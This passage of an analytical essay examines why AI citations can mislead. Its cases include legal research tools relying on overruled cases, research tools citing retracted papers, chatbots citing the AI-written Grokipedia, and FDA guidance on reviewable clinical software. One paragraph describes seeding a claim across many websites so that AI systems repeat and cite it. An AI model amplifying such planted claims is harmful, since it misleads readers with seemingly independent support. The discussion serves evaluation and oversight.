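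Lexis+ AI made the same mistake about abortion in a way that is harder to catch. In a trial run before the main test, it cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*. No court had overturned that decision, and LexisNexis's own system marked its status with a positive symbol. But the answer relied on the decision's description of an earlier case, *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled. A lawyer who checked the status of the cited case would have found nothing wrong.

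The facts can also change after the system has answered. In spring 2024, Ask Practical Law AI wrote that the law could stop people under domestic-violence restraining orders from buying guns in the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. Magesh and colleagues counted this as a hallucination because the cited article reported that the Fifth Circuit's appeals court had struck down the federal ban on possession. That June, the Supreme Court reversed the appeals court, so an answer that accurately repeated the article would have been wrong from then on.

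A journal can retract a paper whose results turn out to be unreliable, but copies stay in circulation. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tested nine free AI tools in the summer of 2025 on the ten most cited retracted articles on record and five recent retractions. They gave each tool an article's keywords and asked for an overview of the topic and a list of relevant papers.

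Microsoft Copilot included the retracted article without a warning in 2 of the 15 cases, and SciSpace did so in 8. The three tools designed for research, SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, failed at least as often as any general chatbot. The researchers also asked each tool to summarize the article and to say whether and why the journal had retracted it. The best performer, ChatGPT 5, handled all five requests correctly for 8 of the 15 articles, while the three research tools did so for none.

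The overview test gave a tool credit for leaving out the retracted article even if the tool had failed to find it, so Copilot's low figure is not evidence that it recognizes retractions. However, the test's keywords described the retracted articles themselves, which made those articles more likely to appear than in an ordinary search.

Asking a chatbot whether a paper is sound is not a reliable check. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a test of 21 chatbots, which on average recognized fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly flagged almost 18 percent of the valid papers by Joachim Boldt, an anaesthetist with many retractions, but only about 4.5 percent of valid papers by other authors. The chatbots therefore seem to have judged papers partly by the author's reputation. Looking a paper up in a retraction database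 would be more reliable.

### Sources that an AI wrote

In October 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by AI. Ammon News' *Latest ChatGPT model uses Elon Musk's Grokipedia as source, tests reveal* reprints a Guardian report. The newspaper's journalists asked GPT-5.2 more than a dozen questions, and the model cited Grokipedia nine times, on subjects including pay in Iran's Basij militia and the life of the historian Sir Richard Evans. heise online's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia* reports that Claude's answers have also included Grokipedia content.

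Indicator's *Grokipedia cites a Nazi forum and fringe conspiracy websites* counted 34 Grokipedia citations of InfoWars, a conspiracy website whose owner repeatedly called the Sandy Hook school shooting a hoax. One of them is in an entry about a false theory that blames Bill and Hillary Clinton for a series of deaths. That citation may support its sentence, which is about what InfoWars has published. A reader could follow a link from a chatbot to a Grokipedia entry, and from there to a conspiracy site, without finding a dead link or an invented title.

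The Guardian's test shows that a widely used assistant cited machine-written articles as references. It does not establish how many of the nine answers were false, and none of the subjects it lists has a known connection to InfoWars. Citing machine-written articles weakens the evidence that a citation normally provides, because a second source adds less confidence the more likely it is to repeat the first one's mistakes. If one model writes an encyclopedia entry and another model, trained on much of the same text, cites it, both may make the same mistake.

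People can also place a claim on several websites so that AI systems will repeat and cite it. An answer that links to five of these sites will look better supported than an answer with one link. The tests described earlier would not expose this. The citations can be fully faithful, since the pages support the claim and the model may have relied on them. To detect the problem, a reader has to find out who published the pages and whether they had independent grounds for the claim.

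### Evidence the reader never sees

Checking every page an answer cites may not reveal a page it should have cited. For example, Lexis+ AI stated that only state courts could hear private lawsuits under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, a federal law against nuisance calls. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2012 that federal courts could hear them too. Magesh and colleagues do not report whether the search failed to find this decision or the model failed to use it. Overall, they found that poor retrieval contributed to 47 percent of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers.

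Westlaw's tool sometimes left out the evidence that would have exposed an error. In an answer about the powers of certain courts, it stated an exception to a general rule without a citation. The wording came from a Missouri decision that the state's supreme court had overruled, and the overruled decision appeared only in the search results below the answer. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool adds citations after it has written the text, and leaves out any case that Westlaw has marked with a red flag. If so, the filter made the error harder to find by removing the citation and leaving the claim in place.

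An answer can mislead by selecting only some of the evidence, even when every source it cites is sound. Suppose researchers run 20 good trials of a drug that does nothing. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, about one trial will appear to show an effect by chance. An answer that accurately describes and links to that trial passes every citation check, but wrongly suggests that the drug has an effect. The audit of research agents that measured "smoothing" looked for this sort of problem and often found it.

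### When nothing comes back

Some answers depend on something not existing, such as an interaction between two drugs or a later ruling on the same point. These answers usually have no page to link to, so the evidence is a search that found nothing. FactFinder had this difficulty with its list of genes that one drug targets and another does not.

Under the closed-world assumption, a database system treats anything absent from its records as false. This suits a library's catalogue, which should list every book the library owns, but not a medical database, which can contain only what someone has studied and entered.

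How strongly a missing record counts as evidence depends on how complete the records are. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 drug pairs interact and that a database contains no false interactions.

| Real interactions that the database includes | Pairs with no record | Of these, pairs that interact |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 920 | 20 (2.2%) |
| 30% | 970 | 70 (7.2%) |

Before the search, the chance that a given pair interacts was 10 percent. Finding no record in the better database lowers it to about 2 percent, while finding none in the worse database hardly changes it. The user sees the same empty result in both cases, and a system that reports "no interaction" is making a much stronger claim than "no record found."

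News events provide a plainer example. On January 3, 2026, the magazine WIRED asked several chatbots about the US invasion of Venezuela and the capture of its president, Nicolás Maduro, just after they happened. According to Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*, which quotes the WIRED article, Perplexity responded that there had been no invasion, that the premise was "not supported by credible reporting or official records", and that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025".

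Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web. So Why Don't They?* suggests that chatbots can misjudge how much effort a question needs and answer from old data. Old data could not contain reports of an event from that morning, so the lack of reports was not evidence that the event hadn't happened. The words "as of late 2025" were a clue to the problem, but the mention of official records made the denial sound as if someone had checked.

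A negative claim about a single document is easier to test. Westlaw's tool wrote that the decision in *Reid v. Fargo* does not mention an earlier case about a ship called the Hesper. But the decision relies on that case, and a lawyer could find the error by searching the text for "Hesper".

### True statements and a false conclusion

Lexis+ AI also answered a question about employees who say their employer punished them for taking family or medical leave. It wrote that the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, had not settled how such employees must prove that the leave caused the punishment. In support, it cited one decision that used a strict test and two that used a looser one.

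Magesh and colleagues do not dispute the description of any of the three decisions. But the strict one was the appeals court's own recent ruling, while the other two were older rulings by lower courts. The appeals court's ruling therefore controls, and the conclusion that the matter was still open is false. An auditor who compared each citation with its decision could have approved all three. To see the mistake, the auditor would also have to know how the courts rank, which lawyers learn in training and judges need not explain in a decision.

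Answers to ordinary questions can fail in the same way. Suppose a town's chatbot writes that the Central branch owns a copy of *Beloved*, that the branch is open until 4 p.m. on Saturday, and that the resident can therefore borrow the book there on Saturday. The catalogue supports the first statement and the hours page supports the second. The third is false if somebody else has borrowed the only copy. It is the statement least likely to have a citation, so an audit that skips uncited statements would find no errors in this answer.

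### What the percentages add up to

It can seem possible to calculate how likely an answer is to be true from how often the separate steps succeed. Suppose that sources support 90 percent of a system's claims, that 95 percent of the sources are true, and that the two are independent. Both conditions then hold for

0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855

or 85.5 percent of claims. If the claims in an answer also succeed or fail independently of one another, both conditions hold for all ten claims of a ten-claim answer with a probability of

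0.855¹⁰ ≈ 0.21

Only about 21 percent of answers would then have ten true and properly supported claims, which is not the same as the probability that an answer is true.

A claim can be true without good support. If half of the 14.5 percent of claims that fail are true anyway, the share of true claims rises to 92.75 percent, and the chance that all ten are true rises to 47 percent.

Independence is also unrealistic. Claims in the same answer often come from the same document, and if that document is wrong, several of them may fail together. If all ten claims rest on one document, the 0.95 chance that the document is right applies only once, and the probability that no claim fails becomes 0.95 × 0.90¹⁰, or about 33 percent. We can therefore tell very little from the rate for single claims alone about how many answers are free of failures. A system could concentrate its failures in a few answers,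 leaving up to 85.5 percent of answers with none, or spread them so evenly that every answer contained at least one.

| Assumption | Probability for a ten-claim answer |
|---|---|
| All claims independent | 21% that all ten have true, supporting sources |
| All ten claims rest on one document | 33% that all ten have true, supporting sources |
| Claims independent, and half of the failed ones true anyway | 47% that all ten are true |

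Even the probability that all ten claims are true can underestimate or overestimate how likely the answer is to serve the reader's purpose. Someone who asks when the library closes can still get a useful answer if the chatbot adds the wrong month for the new roof, so the probability is too low when the error is only in a detail. It is too high when the claims are true but the conclusion is false, as with the three decisions on family leave. Multiplying support rates can't account for that error because it isn't in any single claim.

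### Finding and correcting errors

People who build these systems can fairly reply that no reference work fully meets this standard either. Textbooks go out of date, and human experts overlook studies. In practice, a source is useful because it gives someone a place to start investigating when an answer is wrong.

The legal study depended on each of the three tools listing the documents it had retrieved. Magesh and colleagues could compare these documents with the answer and often distinguish a bad search from a misread case. But they could not see which excerpts the model had received, so for the question about bankruptcy deadlines, they could not tell whether the excerpt lacked the crucial information or the model had failed to use it.

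Sources also let people correct many answers at once. When a journal retracts a paper, a program can search a hospital's saved answers for links to the paper and alert everyone who received one of those answers. Without the links, nobody would know which answers to review. When the source is a database, an engineer can correct a faulty record, rerun the saved queries and see which results change.

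An auditor can also rerun a query, but will get the original result only if the firm kept a copy of the data as it was at the time. Someone refused a loan because of a supposed unpaid debt can dispute the record of that debt, which is much easier than disputing a score that comes with no explanation.

Auditors distinguish preventive controls, which stop errors, from detective controls, which help people find them afterwards. *Providing Citations and Source Traceability for AI-Generated Information*, guidance from FINOS, an open-source foundation for the financial industry, calls citations a "detective mechanism". It recommends that firms link each part of an answer to the exact passage behind it, check for dead links, and cite the document version the system used. It also advises them to tell users that a citation does not necessarily validate the source's "truth, quality, or currentness".

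Classifying citations as a detective control is sound, but such a control works only if someone uses it. Few readers open links, so a bank that depends on citations to catch errors needs staff whose job is to check a sample of answers. FINOS also wants systems to indicate when a statement came from the model's training and has no supporting document, which nobody can yet do reliably.

Magesh and colleagues observe that lawyers who verify every statement by hand may lose the time the tool was supposed to save, but they may breach their professional duties if they don't.

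### A law that relies on inspection

US law treats the chance to check a recommendation as a reason for lighter regulation. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. In 2016, Congress excluded some programs that help health professionals make decisions about patients. To qualify, a program must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
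- It works with medical information, such as patient records and clinical guidelines.
- It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
- Its purpose is to let that professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA's current nonbinding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 29, 2026), explains how a developer can meet the fourth condition. A list of links would not be nearly enough. Many of the guidance's recommendations address ways a traceable answer can still be wrong.

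| What can go wrong | What the FDA recommends showing, or gives as an example |
|---|---|
| The source is out of date | The date or version of a clinical guideline |
| The selection is unfair | How the developer chose the clinical studies, and how strong each one is |
| The evidence comes from different patients | A description of the data, so that a doctor can judge whether it fits their own patients |
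| A record is missing | Any expected information about the patient that the software did not have |
| The conclusion does not follow | How the patient's details match the criteria in the guideline |

For this, the doctor needs evidence that they can compare with the patient, but does not need to know how a model computed its recommendation. The condition therefore concerns support and reasoning more than faithfulness.

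The weakness is that a program can meet the condition even if the doctors who use it never review anything, because the condition depends on what the software is meant to make possible. The FDA recognizes the risk of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. It does not accept that software for urgent decisions can meet the condition, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a suggestion. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the agency still has not made clear which decisions count as time-critical.

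A doctor who has time to check a recommendation may still not do it. The guidance mentions that some developers may need usability tests, but even if doctors can review a recommendation during a test, they may not do so on an ordinary working day.

The guidance contains little about generative systems specifically. It mentions "AI/ML techniques" as one example of a method that a developer should describe, and Covington lists AI among the subjects the guidance does not address. A system that retrieves a guideline and shows how a patient meets its criteria could provide much of what the FDA recommends. A model that answers from its training probably could not, because nobody can identify the studies behind a particular recommendation. The exclusion also covers only software for professionals. The FDA still considers a program that gives the same recommendations to patients a device, although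 the agency does not enforce its requirements against every such program.

In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper does not change policy and is not draft guidance. MedTech Dive reported in September that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way, so the paper's questions are mostly about future products.

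Some of them concern who can check an answer. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is considering whether systems for patients carry more risk because patients are less able to judge the output, and asks about generalists who use a tool in a specialist's field. The agency also raises the case of a chatbot that starts with general information and gradually moves to telling the user what to do. Such a chatbot could meet the conditions for exclusion at the start of a conversation but no longer meet them by the end.

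The discussion paper also describes ways to assess a system without relying on each user to spot errors. Developers could test its clinical knowledge and safety on benchmarks, then run it alongside real care without letting it affect patients. After it goes on sale, clinicians could regularly review samples of its output. These checks can catch errors that a doctor reading a single answer is unlikely to notice, such as an important study that the search never returned. To catch such errors, the graders must have looked for the evidence themselves.
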